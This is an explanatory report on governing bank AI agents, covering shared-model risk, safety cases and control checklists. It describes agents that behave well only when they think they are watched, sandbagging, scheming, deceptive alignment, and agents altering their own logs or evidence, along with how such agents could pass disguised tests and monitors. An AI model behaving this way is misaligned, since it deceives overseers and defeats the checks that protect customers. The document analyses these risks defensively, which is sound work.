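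The objection is that a second supplier's model makes errors of its own. Suppose the bank's current model makes one bad transfer in 100,000 sessions and the alternative makes one in 20,000. At a million sessions a year, the current model would make 10 bad transfers, while splitting the sessions evenly between the two would produce 30. The bank would also have to repeat its vendor due diligence and maintain two sets of instructions, because wording that works with one model may fail with the other. The two models also might not fail independently. Developers train their models in similar ways, and Nagaraj and Lee suspect that a persuasive false story will carry over between models more easily than a technical exploit.

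The objection is strong against an even split, but much weaker against keeping a second model validated and in limited use. The bank could give it 5% of sessions, or have it check large transfers before they are sent. It would add few errors in either role, and staff would know how to work with it if the main model had to be switched off.

When several agents fail together, a bank can't tell from the total whether they share a fault, infected one another or followed one another's lead. Nagaraj and Lee point out that separating these explanations takes an experiment. The bank could run one by preventing some of its agents from reading the others' messages or notes and comparing the results.

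### What needs a supervisor or an industry body

No bank can see how many of its competitors rent the same model. If most large banks use it for payments, a bad update could misdirect money at all of them on the same day, and each would find its standby staff and correspondent banks busy with the same problem. Developers know their own customers, but only a supervisor could find out how many banks share a model, by asking every bank which model and version each of its agents runs on.

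Banks also have too little reason to protect one another. A bank that removes a dangerous permission bears the full cost, but part of the benefit goes to other firms that its agents would otherwise have infected. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that firms left to themselves will spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows the further an infection can spread. A widely used model is also a better target if the same attack works on every firm that rents it.

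Nagaraj and Lee note that an organisation may have seen one event that hit all its agents, or none, which is far too few to estimate how often such events occur. An industry body could pool reports from banks, including near misses, to give each bank slightly more evidence. A group of banks could also negotiate with a developer to stagger its updates, so that the banks don't all change models in the same week.

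Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. A strict cap would raise the objection about second suppliers on a larger scale, since it would push some banks from a better model to a worse one. Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how often different developers' models fail together, which can't be determined from illustrative parameters. Collecting the register of models would be much less burdensome and would show how concentrated the banks are. The OCC doesn't currently ask banks to add up their AI risk even within one firm, so American supervisors would have to start by requesting that information.

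## Can an assurance case make the argument for an agent's safety?

Before a bank lets its customer-service agent send money, someone needs to explain why the bank's tests, the developer's system card and the limits on the agent's permissions justify doing so. An assurance case sets out that explanation as a written argument, and is called a safety case when it concerns safety. A good safety case can support a claim that losses caused by the agent will stay below a stated limit, but not yet a claim that the agent is aligned, because much of the evidence comes from tests that the agent may recognise as tests.

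### The parts of a case

An assurance case starts with a top claim and its context, meaning the system, setting and period the claim covers. The writer divides the claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an access record.

Evidence needs an argument to support a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim we are examining. If the evidence is that 3,000 test transfers reached the right accounts, someone still has to justify the argument connecting that result to the claim that live transfers will too.

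A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. For example, the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026, *Defeater Cards*). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, reasons to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want writers to search for defeaters systematically and record them in the case, as engineers record hazards in a log. Someone then has to accept any remaining doubt, much as a risk owner accepts residual risk.

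Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the strategy for dividing a claim, and circles contain references to evidence. The other common notation, Claims–Arguments–Evidence, has similar parts with plainer names. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

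### From a reactor fire to AI models

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale. Britain's offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and its railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. The most recent sector to adopt them is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

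Safety cases were part of a shift among regulators from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and leaving operators to argue that they had met them. This approach suits industries that change faster than regulators can rewrite the rules. American bank agencies cited the speed of change as a reason to leave AI agents out of their April 2026 guidance, but a regulator that sets goals could treat it as a reason to ask for a safety case.

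Researchers began to apply the method to the most advanced AI models in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls are strong enough to stop it.
- The model could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

A bank that limits its agent's transfers is relying on controls. An alignment researcher wants to know whether the third argument holds.

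Later that year, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, urged developers to start producing and sharing safety cases. They warned that nobody yet knew how to assure more dangerous future systems, and that developers and regulators would need more capacity to review the arguments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made this a research programme. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* explained that capability tests were enough for some severe risks because existing models lacked the relevant capabilities, but that stronger models would need other arguments. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* described a template, published with the Centre for the Governance of AI, for arguing that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. Inability arguments are the easiest to test, but they are also the first to stop holding, since developers are trying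 to make their models more capable. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks.

### A short case for the customer-service agent

Suppose the bank's agent makes about 9,000 external transfers in 90 days. Its risk team proposes the top claim that, over the next 90 days, the agent's external transfers will cause the bank no more than $600,000 in unrecoverable losses. The team divides the claim as follows. All the evidence in this example is invented.

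| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software refuses any transfer above $8,000, and any that would take all copies of the agent above $200,000 in 24 hours | A computer-checked proof about the payment software and a review of the agent's login | An old system still accepts the login |
| The agent misdirects fewer than 1 in 1,000 transfers | 3,000 test transfers without an error | The agent may recognise tests |
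| If a sudden fault misdirects many transfers, staff find it and stop the agent within two days | A drill with planted bad transfers | Staff knew the drill was coming |
| Once staff stop the agent, it makes no more transfers in the 90 days | A test of the suspension switch and a written rule | A manager restores the permission to clear a backlog |
| The model, tools and instructions stay the same | The vendor contract and a daily check of the version number | The vendor changes the model without changing the number |

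If all five sub-claims hold, losses can arise in two ways. Ordinary errors at the maximum rate would misdirect about nine transfers, costing up to $72,000. A sudden fault could use the full $200,000 daily limit for two days, costing another $400,000. Together these losses total $472,000, which leaves some room for bad luck.

Evaluation awareness is an undercutting defeater for the second sub-claim because it weakens the reason for believing that this agent doesn't misdirect money, without showing that it does. Models can often tell tests from real use, though it is less clear how much this changes their behaviour. Suppose the agent makes every test transfer correctly but misdirects 1 in 100 when it takes the session to be real. That is about one bad transfer a day, which staff looking for a sudden fault might not notice. Over 90 days, these transfers could cost $720,000, which would make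 the top claim false.

The bank would do better to change the system than to run more tests, which the agent might also recognise. The payment software could send every customer a message naming the recipient, and the bank could withdraw the agent's permission once confirmed losses reach $150,000. If every bad transfer is discovered within two days, undiscovered transfers can add at most $400,000. The total loss is then limited to about $550,000, however the agent behaves in tests. The argument now depends on customers reading their messages, but the bank can check its records to see how quickly customers have reported misdirected payments.

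No such change would make a case for alignment succeed. If the top claim were that the agent pursues what the bank intends even when no one is checking, a limit on transfers would be irrelevant, and evaluation awareness would undermine most of the evidence. An honest writer would have to leave the claim unsupported.

The case for limited losses is also narrow because it covers only external transfers. The agent tends to refund anyone who sounds annoyed, which could cost about $200,000 in the same period without making the top claim false. A reader can at least see that the case omits refunds.

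### How doubt adds up

The top claim holds only if every sub-claim holds, so small doubts accumulate. If the five sub-claims are independent and the bank is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the top claim is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%. To be 95% confident in the top claim, it would need to be about 99% confident in each sub-claim.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this calculation for a small part of the cyberattack template, an argument that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument has seven parts, counting the assumptions that link evidence to claims, so 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% in each part. When they used more ordinary illustrative figures, such as 60% for detecting an attack within a day, overall confidence was only 20%.

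Multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim is right only if the doubts are independent. They often aren't, because the same team or budget may be behind several sub-claims. A cautious alternative is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%, which gives the minimum overall confidence however the doubts are related. With five doubts of 5% each, overall confidence is 75% if no two sub-claims ever fail together and 95% if they always all fail together.

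Under both methods, adding a sixth sub-claim to cover a neglected risk lowers the overall confidence, so a thorough case can look weaker than one that ignores the risk. A second argument for the same conclusion raises confidence if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments, each 77% likely to hold, would both fail only about 5% of the time. But if both rely on tests that the agent recognises as tests, the second adds much less confidence.

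The percentages are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small OpenAI model how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold up. The copies put seven of them between 62% and 73%. They put the eighth, that a model schemes to get around the training meant to reveal its abilities, at 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers. The method had done reasonably well on a selected set of forecasting questions, but the copies share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that 19% is right.

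Some practitioners count defeaters instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score of defeaters resolved out of defeaters found, such as four out of five. This avoids invented percentages, but it gives evaluation awareness the same weight as staff knowing about a drill in advance. The bank should use either kind of number to find its weakest sub-claim and be reluctant to report the total to its board.

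### What six reviewers found

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a later review by six people from outside the company, led by Stephen Barrett. Each worked on it about a day a week for three months.

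DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that the model being assessed lacked these abilities.

The reviewers challenged the first step, the idea that severe harm takes exceptional stealth, with counterexamples. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. No stealth was needed, because the code already had access to the market and the ordinary controls failed. This was an accident rather than sabotage, but it is still a fair challenge. A bank's agent that can send money has the same kind of access.

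The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. It also hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion.

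They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it only as research. They also praised it as unusually explicit, which made the review possible. Outsiders could identify the exact premise that the Knight Capital example called into question, which they couldn't have done if DeepMind had said only that the model had passed its safety tests.

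### Do these cases come too late?

Feakins and colleagues object that alignment researchers use the term "safety case" but follow too little of the practice behind it. The usual alignment safety case starts with a finished model, whereas engineers in aviation or nuclear power start the case early in development and update it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepts the remaining risk. A risk officer would recognise nearly all of these steps.

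Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to the record of safety cases in other industries. That record is no reason to expect the same results if they leave out the practices behind it. Without those practices, a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. This is called "paper safety", a term associated with the official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft.

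Feakins and colleagues also question the focus on catastrophe. If a flawed goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, they ask, who decides when it has reached that point? A bank would want to know about such a goal long before then.

There are some good replies. The field is only a few years old. Feakins and colleagues accept that its testing is rigorous and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. A bank that rents a model has no influence over how the developer trained it, so the bank's case has to treat the model as finished. But the bank designs everything around the model, and the case can still guide that work. In the example above, a doubt about the tests led to a new rule for withdrawing the agent's permission.

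Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its products, and built a case about the risk that the agent might scheme. Working out what the decision-makers needed to understand led the researchers to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. This is encouraging, but the evidence is modest because they tried their own method on an invented company.

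### A case against deceptive alignment

Feakins and colleagues sketch a better case themselves. Its top claim is that a given AI system does not lead to catastrophe in a given setting. They divide this by hazardous event, and one of the two events they work through is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They argue that the developer has controlled this risk during development, at deployment and afterwards. Four kinds of evidence support the argument:

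- Training that supervises the model's reasoning, or has models debate, makes its written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reaches its answers.
- Researchers examine the model's internals and find signs that it knows it is being tested in fewer than X% of examples.
- Training the model to reason about its safety rules, together with oversight by another model, reduces deceptive behaviour by X%.
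- Monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning with X% accuracy, compared with human reviewers.

Every X is a placeholder, because Feakins and colleagues meant to illustrate a structure. The structure is good, and it includes a measure of evaluation awareness, which many test reports leave out. But filling in the numbers would not complete the case, because nobody has established how large or small each X has to be. For instance, there is no standard for judging whether the 43% figure for test awareness in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 is too high.

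Elsewhere in the paper, Feakins and colleagues mention one real result, reported by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which a training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. That rate comes from test scenarios and doesn't carry over to a bank. If it did, 1% of a million sessions a year would be 10,000, and a bank couldn't accept that many without controls on what the agent can do in them.

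The sketch also shows how hard their standard is to meet. They want safety to come from decisions made throughout development. But for deceptive alignment, the clearest example of such a decision is the choice of training method, and developers still have to test the model to measure that method's effect.

### Does the format bias the writer?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a collection of expert views, he says that writing a safety case would probably have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because they would be arguing that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence of risk and published it in risk reports. He worries especially about tests that would go into a safety case if the results were good but would change nobody's plans if they were bad.

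In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce strong cases at all. He suggests that such a case might have to show a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. This doubt applies much less to a bank's claim about $600,000, which is far easier to support. The worry about bias still applies in full, because the team that wants to launch the agent will usually write the case.

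Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 framework, replies in the same collection that most of the value of writing a safety case is clearer thinking. Trying to write a complete case made him notice that a fault can be too rare to appear in tests and still common enough to occur in use. For example, one copy of a model might turn hostile and then persuade the others to do the same. He concluded that developers may need a mix of models whose faults are unrelated, which he says he wouldn't otherwise have been considering. Even so, he agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are the better approach for now, partly because publishing a full safety case takes more work than it is worth.

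In their 2025 work on confidence, Barrett and colleagues accept that the writers of an assurance case will be biased and propose that other people challenge them. As in a trial, one side would argue that the system is safe and the other would look for flaws. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, reportedly in part because the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

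The comparison with a trial holds only if the two sides are fairly matched, and six people working one day a week can't match a large developer. A bank is better placed than most firms because its three lines of defence already separate those who run the agent from those who challenge them. The head of customer operations could write the case, and the risk function could write a counter-case for the opposite conclusion, that the agent will lose more than $600,000. If the risk function tries seriously and can't make that argument convincing, the committee has learned more than it would from another page of favourable evidence.

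Neither the assurance case nor the counter-case can fully make up for an agent's influence on the evidence. Unlike a reactor, an agent may behave better when it is being inspected, and it may write its own logs. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list attacks on the assurance process itself as a possible route to harm, so whoever writes the counter-case should ask which evidence the agent could have altered.

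### Who writes the part about the model?

Habli and colleagues describe one possible structure for a complete case, the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"). It has an ethical part, which weighs safety against values such as fairness and privacy, and a part about the whole system in its setting. Arguments about the models sit beneath these two parts, with different patterns for models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models.

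The bank can write the ethical and system parts of the customer-service agent's assurance case because it knows its customers, permissions and staff. The part about the general-purpose model has to come largely from Anthropic, which trained it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that customers would benefit from such a component safety case, but that developers don't currently provide them. System cards and risk reports contain some of the evidence, but they don't include an argument that connects it to a bank's use.

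Government testers can supply some of the missing evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed instances. The bank could cite this as outside evidence that those models don't readily work against the people they serve. It would still have to argue that behaviour in a research laboratory carries over to a payments desk, and the doubt about test awareness applies here too.

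Until developers provide more, the bank should state in its assurance case that it has no adequate argument about the model's aims, and the case should not depend on one.

### What a risk committee gains, and what it costs

A risk committee often receives a list with a pass or fail beside each item. In the example above, "Agent tested: pass" would be true even though the tests may not reveal how the agent treats real customers. An assurance case shows the committee which sub-claim the tests support and what would follow if the tests were misleading. It also shows that a proof about the payment software supports a different sub-claim that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

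A case also records dissent. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. The card records who raised the doubt and how they found it, which part of the system it affects, how serious it is, and what risk remains after any fix. It also records the arguments on each side, including those the team rejected. For evaluation awareness, the bank's card might record that a validator raised the doubt before launch, that the team responded with the $150,000 rule, and that the validator still objects to any claim about the agent's aims. Anyone reviewing a later request for higher transfer limits can then read that objection.

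Skilled labor is the largest cost of an assurance case. One round of reviewing DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and few banks could match the reviewers' backgrounds in safety engineering and machine learning. The developer may also replace the model before a three-month review is finished. A bank can reduce the work by minimizing the number of sub-claims that depend on the model. In the revised example, a new version of the model mainly requires new tests, and the evidence about the payment software remains valid.

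A committee can also approve a case without understanding it, especially now that AI can write a fluent one. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason from it, predict what would change it, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also list what they don't understand. For example, a member might have to predict which sub-claims fail if the vendor replaces the model on day 40. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on anyone.

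There is also little firm evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Because the benefit is uncertain and a full case clearly takes expert time, a bank shouldn't write one for every agent. It can probably do without one for an agent that only drafts replies. Reviewers' time is better used on an agent that can send money to other banks, and they should start before anyone has announced a launch date.

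## What changes when an alignment concern becomes a control checklist?

When an alignment concern becomes a control on a checklist, it gains an owner, a deadline and a budget, but it also narrows to what someone can test by the deadline. This works fairly well for the concern that an agent may exceed its authority, because the organization can turn it into permissions and limits. But if the concern is that an agent behaves well only when it believes it is watched, the control can be marked as passed on very little evidence, because the agent may have believed it was watched during the test.

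### How to write and test a control

A control starts with an objective, which is a statement of what should be true. Someone then needs an activity that makes it true or checks whether it is, an owner, a frequency, and evidence that the activity took place. For the customer-service agent's refunds, a control might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | The agent refunds only charges that went through twice |
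| Activity | Software compares each refund with the ledger, and an analyst investigates any mismatch |
| Owner | The head of customer operations |
| Frequency | Every business day |
| Evidence | The dated list of mismatches, with the analyst's notes |

Auditors test a control in two ways. In a test of design, they check whether the activity would meet the objective if staff carried it out perfectly. Comparing refunds with the agent's own case notes would fail this test, because the agent could write a false note. In a test of operation, they check whether staff actually did the work, usually from a sample. If an auditor samples 25 days and finds a completed review for each, they can be 95% confident that the analyst skipped no more than about 11% of days. That rate is tolerable here, because a skipped day mostly means the bank finds a bad refund later.

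An agent can handle the same request differently from one session to the next, so an auditor needs to test a sample of cases, as for an employee. A hurried auditor might test only one, because an agent is also software. When software applies a fixed rule, auditors often test one case and rely on the result until somebody changes the program.

The kind of evidence matters as much as the amount. Hsu and colleagues propose labeling each piece of evidence as measured, read from the system's settings, taken from a document or accepted on an owner's word. In their example, a policy grants an agent read-only access, but the agent's login can also write. An auditor who reads only the policy will pass that control, although trying the login would show that it fails.

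*Control 2.6* shows how much detail a real control needs. It is an entry in FSI-AgentGov, an open-source catalogue for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's products. Its objective is to govern customer-facing agents as rigorously as traditional models, although federal guidance no longer covers such agents. It divides the work among eight roles, from the agent's owner to internal audit, and calls for a quarterly monitoring report. According to the entry, one Microsoft product keeps session transcripts for only 28 days. A test of the control's design should therefore catch that a validator who waited until the end of the quarter could read less than a third of the transcripts, unless somebody had exported the rest.

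### From "only when watched" to a green cell

Suppose a researcher warns the bank that its agent may behave well only when it believes it is being watched. The risk team turns the warning into a control in four steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | What the risk team writes | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Control objective | The agent follows procedure equally well in tests and in live service | The possible motive, and the agent's beliefs (it may also feel watched in live service) |
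| Quarterly test | Staff make 200 requests as open tests and 200 disguised as customers, then compare how often the agent skips the identity check | Situations nobody staged, such as a night when the reviewers are offline, and every other kind of misconduct |
| Pass mark | The two rates differ by no more than two percentage points | The uncertainty in the measurement |
| Dashboard | A green cell labelled "Agent behaviour consistent" | The sample size, the date, the quality of the disguise and the researcher's doubts |

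The risk team can defend each step in turning the concern into a checklist, because nobody can test a motive directly or stage every situation. Without a pass mark, people would argue over every result, and a board has no time to read 400 transcripts.

Even so, an agent that passes may skip many more checks when it thinks it is unwatched. Suppose it skips the check in two of the open tests and four of the disguised ones. The difference is one percentage point, so the control passes. But with samples this small, the true difference could plausibly be three points, which would be a fail. If the agent treated all of its million live sessions a year as unwatched, three points would mean 30,000 more skipped checks than the bank would expect from the open tests.

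The quality of the disguise matters even more. Suppose the agent skips the check in 1% of sessions when it thinks it is watched and in 5% when it doesn't, a difference of four points. If it sees through 90% of the disguises, its rate in the disguised sessions is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. The measured difference is then only 0.4 points, and the control passes comfortably. An agent that saw through every disguise would show no difference. So the better the agent is at recognising tests, the more easily it passes, even though that ability makes the researcher's concern serious.

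A fail would be far more informative than a pass. If the agent skipped the check in ten disguised sessions and no open ones, the bank would have good reason to immediately suspend its permission to send money. That possibility alone makes the test worth running, as long as nobody treats a pass as equally strong evidence for keeping the permission in place.

A developer can replace a model between two quarterly tests, so the control should lapse whenever the model changes, and its cell in the checklist should not be green until someone has repeated the test.

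Some of the information lost at the last step is easy to restore. Hsu and colleagues would attach to each claim a statement of what it doesn't cover, any open findings, and limits on its interpretation. The bank could write "No difference in 200 disguised sessions; agent may have recognised them" in its cell, which a committee can read in a few seconds. It could also add a grey status for "not established", so the validator doesn't have to choose between green and red. Grey is the accurate colour for this control, though managers will probably dislike it because it gives them nothing to fix.

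### Why limits on authority translate better

If the researcher warns that the agent may exceed its authority, the control objective is that the agent cannot make a payment the bank has not authorised it to make. This objective leaves out why the agent might try, but the bank can refuse the payment without knowing why.

The activity is a set of restrictions. The payment software refuses any transfer above $8,000, and the agent's login doesn't work on the payroll system. To test them, someone logs in with the agent's credentials and tries each forbidden action, and the test passes only if every attempt fails. A green cell then means that the bank's systems refused everything the tester tried on a certain date. It leaves out situations that nobody tried, such as an old system that still accepts the login, but the bank can look for those in its access records.

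This test works better because it doesn't involve the agent. The payment software refuses a $9,000 transfer whether or not the agent can recognise a test. The bank can also list the systems that a login reaches, but nobody can list all the situations in which an agent might think it is unobserved.

Large banks already describe agents in these terms. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorganChase listed its practices for governing agents, which include giving each one a defined identity and delegated authority, limiting its access to what it needs, and setting boundaries beyond which it must escalate. Nearly all of these practices can become settings that someone can check.

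The control above still leaves out part of the alignment concern. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, distinguishes an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. The control restricts only access, so the agent can pass the check every quarter and still refund customers because they sound annoyed. To enforce the intended authority as well, the bank needs the daily comparison with the ledger.

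Testing one login at a time can also miss what several agents do together. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it. None of them could complete the payment alone, so the tester has to try the whole chain.

A successful control can hide evidence about alignment. If the agent tries to reach the payroll system 40 times in a month and fails each time, the control has worked and the cell stays green. An alignment researcher would want to know about those attempts immediately. The bank should send refused attempts to someone whose job is to ask why the agent made them.

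### What the published lists contain

Firms seldom write every control themselves. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, FINOS argued that when firms each turn general principles into their own controls, they duplicate work and nobody can compare the results. This is a good argument for shared lists, but every firm that adopts one also inherits its omissions.

The current version of FINOS's framework has 17 preventive measures, along with others that detect problems. One filters confidential data before an AI system can read it. Another, *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, separates agents so that if one malfunctions or is compromised by an attacker, the others keep working properly. That would help regardless of the first agent's goal. But FINOS chose its measures to address the risks in its catalogue, which has no entry for an agent that pursues its own goal.

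The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and calls each adaptation an overlay. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposes overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but the project has so far published only an outline, which covers AI that makes predictions. In that outline, dated January, NIST (2026) put the volume on agents last in the series and expected to finish all the volumes in 2027. A bank that reports today that it follows NIST's overlay for agents is therefore citing an overlay that NIST has not yet published.

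The outline names 59 controls for possible inclusion. Sixteen come from NIST's system and information integrity family, and 11 from its system and services acquisition family. None is about what a model is trying to do, not even "Predictable Behavior", which is part of a control on validating inputs. The omission is deliberate, since the project's purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

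The longest list comes from the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) describes it as 230 controls. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), the 230 items are control objectives, and a companion guide gives five sample controls for each, or 1,150 in all. KPMG, an accounting firm, contributed to the framework and sells help with using it. A firm that has barely started with AI has 21 objectives to meet, while a bank whose agent acts on its own with sensitive data would probably have all 230.

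The institute sorts the objectives into four functions: govern (81), map (47), measure (59) and manage (43). It also assigns each one to a principle, such as safety, security, privacy, fairness or accountability. No principle is specifically about an agent's aims, though a bank could put tests of them under safety or reliability. KPMG quotes one objective in full, to keep track of the laws that apply to AI and build them into the firm's policies. This is sensible, but a bank could do it without running its agent.

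FSI-AgentGov is easier to count. *Control 2.6* names 21 related controls, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access, identity and platform | 4 | Separation of duties; an identity for each agent |
| Data and logs | 4 | Audit logs; checks on the documents an agent reads |
| Inventory, changes and other governance work | 7 | Agent inventory; vendor management; incident reports |
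| Testing and monitoring of behaviour | 6 | Tests before launch; bias tests; usage analytics |
| The agent's aims | 0 | |

Some of these could reasonably go in a different row, but not in the last one. The catalogue's security list, *Pillar 1*, has a similar emphasis. Its first 24 controls fall under headings such as access management, data protection and threat detection. The six controls on behaviour come closest to the researcher's concerns. *Control 2.6* mentions ready-made measures, including whether the agent completes its tasks and calls the right tools, but none compares how the agent behaves when watched with how it behaves when unwatched. A bank could add that comparison as a custom measure.

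Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls in six layers, and a few in their "model layer" involve the agent's intentions. For example, the agent writes out its plan before it acts and flags any step it can't undo. These controls are useful against honest mistakes but weaker against an agent that hides what it is doing, because the agent itself writes the plan.

At least one organisation is trying to address alignment concerns directly. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* describes an addition to the Cloud Security Alliance's list of AI controls, for scenarios such as the loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. The alliance planned to introduce it in four phases between June 2026 and December 2027, with a focus on what firms can test in systems already in use. Because the addition targets irreversible harm to society, it may not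 help much with smaller failures, such as an agent that gives too many refunds.

Most of these lists are about security, and restricting an agent's access limits the harm it can do whatever its aims are, so it would be unfair to call a count of zero a failure. An item that said "ensure that the agent's aims are good" would produce little more than a signed form. The danger is that a board will hear that the bank meets all 230 objectives and assume that at least one of them covers alignment.

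### Can a person approve every action?

When a bank can't test an agent's aims, it can have a person check what the agent does. The OCC's November framework describes two forms of this. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a human *in* the loop reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a human *on* the loop monitors the agent and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. For the customer-service agent, prior approval suits transfers to other banks, and monitoring suits refunds, which staff can reverse. Someone who can only watch irrevocable transfers go out is not on the loop in the OCC's sense, because they have no practical ability to stop one.

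The OCC suggests taking the volume of actions into account, which matters because reviewers' time is limited. A reviewer who approves 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each, enough to read a name and an amount but not to read the customer's messages and check the invoice. At that speed, reviewing a million sessions a year with 12 consequential steps each would take 60,000 hours, or about 33 full-time reviewers. At five minutes per step, which is closer to a real review, the bank would need more than 550.

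British regulators and firms have reached a similar view. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February that established ideas about controls were under strain as AI agents moved into core processes. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a central banking forum that putting a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board had suggested that it matters more for firms to keep overall accountability.

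Their doubts are well founded for refunds and case notes, but less so for the few actions that nobody can reverse, such as external transfers. Overall accountability determines who answers for a lost transfer, but it doesn't recover the money. If the agent makes about 100 external transfers a day, reviewing each one for five minutes takes a little over eight hours, which the bank can staff.

It is harder to know whether the reviewer would catch a bad transfer. Hsu and colleagues draw on automation research, including experiments on complacency and studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, which suggests that people who supervise a usually reliable system tend to become disengaged, slow to react and quick to approve. The bank's reviewer would be in that position. If one transfer in 1,000 is wrong, someone who reviews 200 an hour will see a bad one about every five hours. Hsu and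 colleagues add that an agent with no human approver but a tested way of stopping safely may be less risky than one that depends on an inattentive person.

None of that research gives a catch rate for bank staff who approve an agent's payments, so the bank has to measure its own, for instance by planting wrong proposals, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, reviewers would have to block 98.3% of irreversible transfers to keep losses within the bank's limit. To show with 95% confidence that they meet that rate, reviewers would need to catch about 175 planted errors in a row.

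If the bank plants so many errors that reviewers come across a wrong proposal every hour, they will probably stay more alert than they would in ordinary work, and they may learn to spot the planted ones. The bank would then be measuring how its reviewers behave when they know they are being tested, a problem it already has with the agent.

An approval log showing that reviewers approve 99.9% of transfers could mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading. The time they spend on each approval helps to tell which. Hsu and colleagues also recommend that the approval screen show the specific account or record that an action will affect, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can't check whether it describes the payment correctly.

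### What the concern gains

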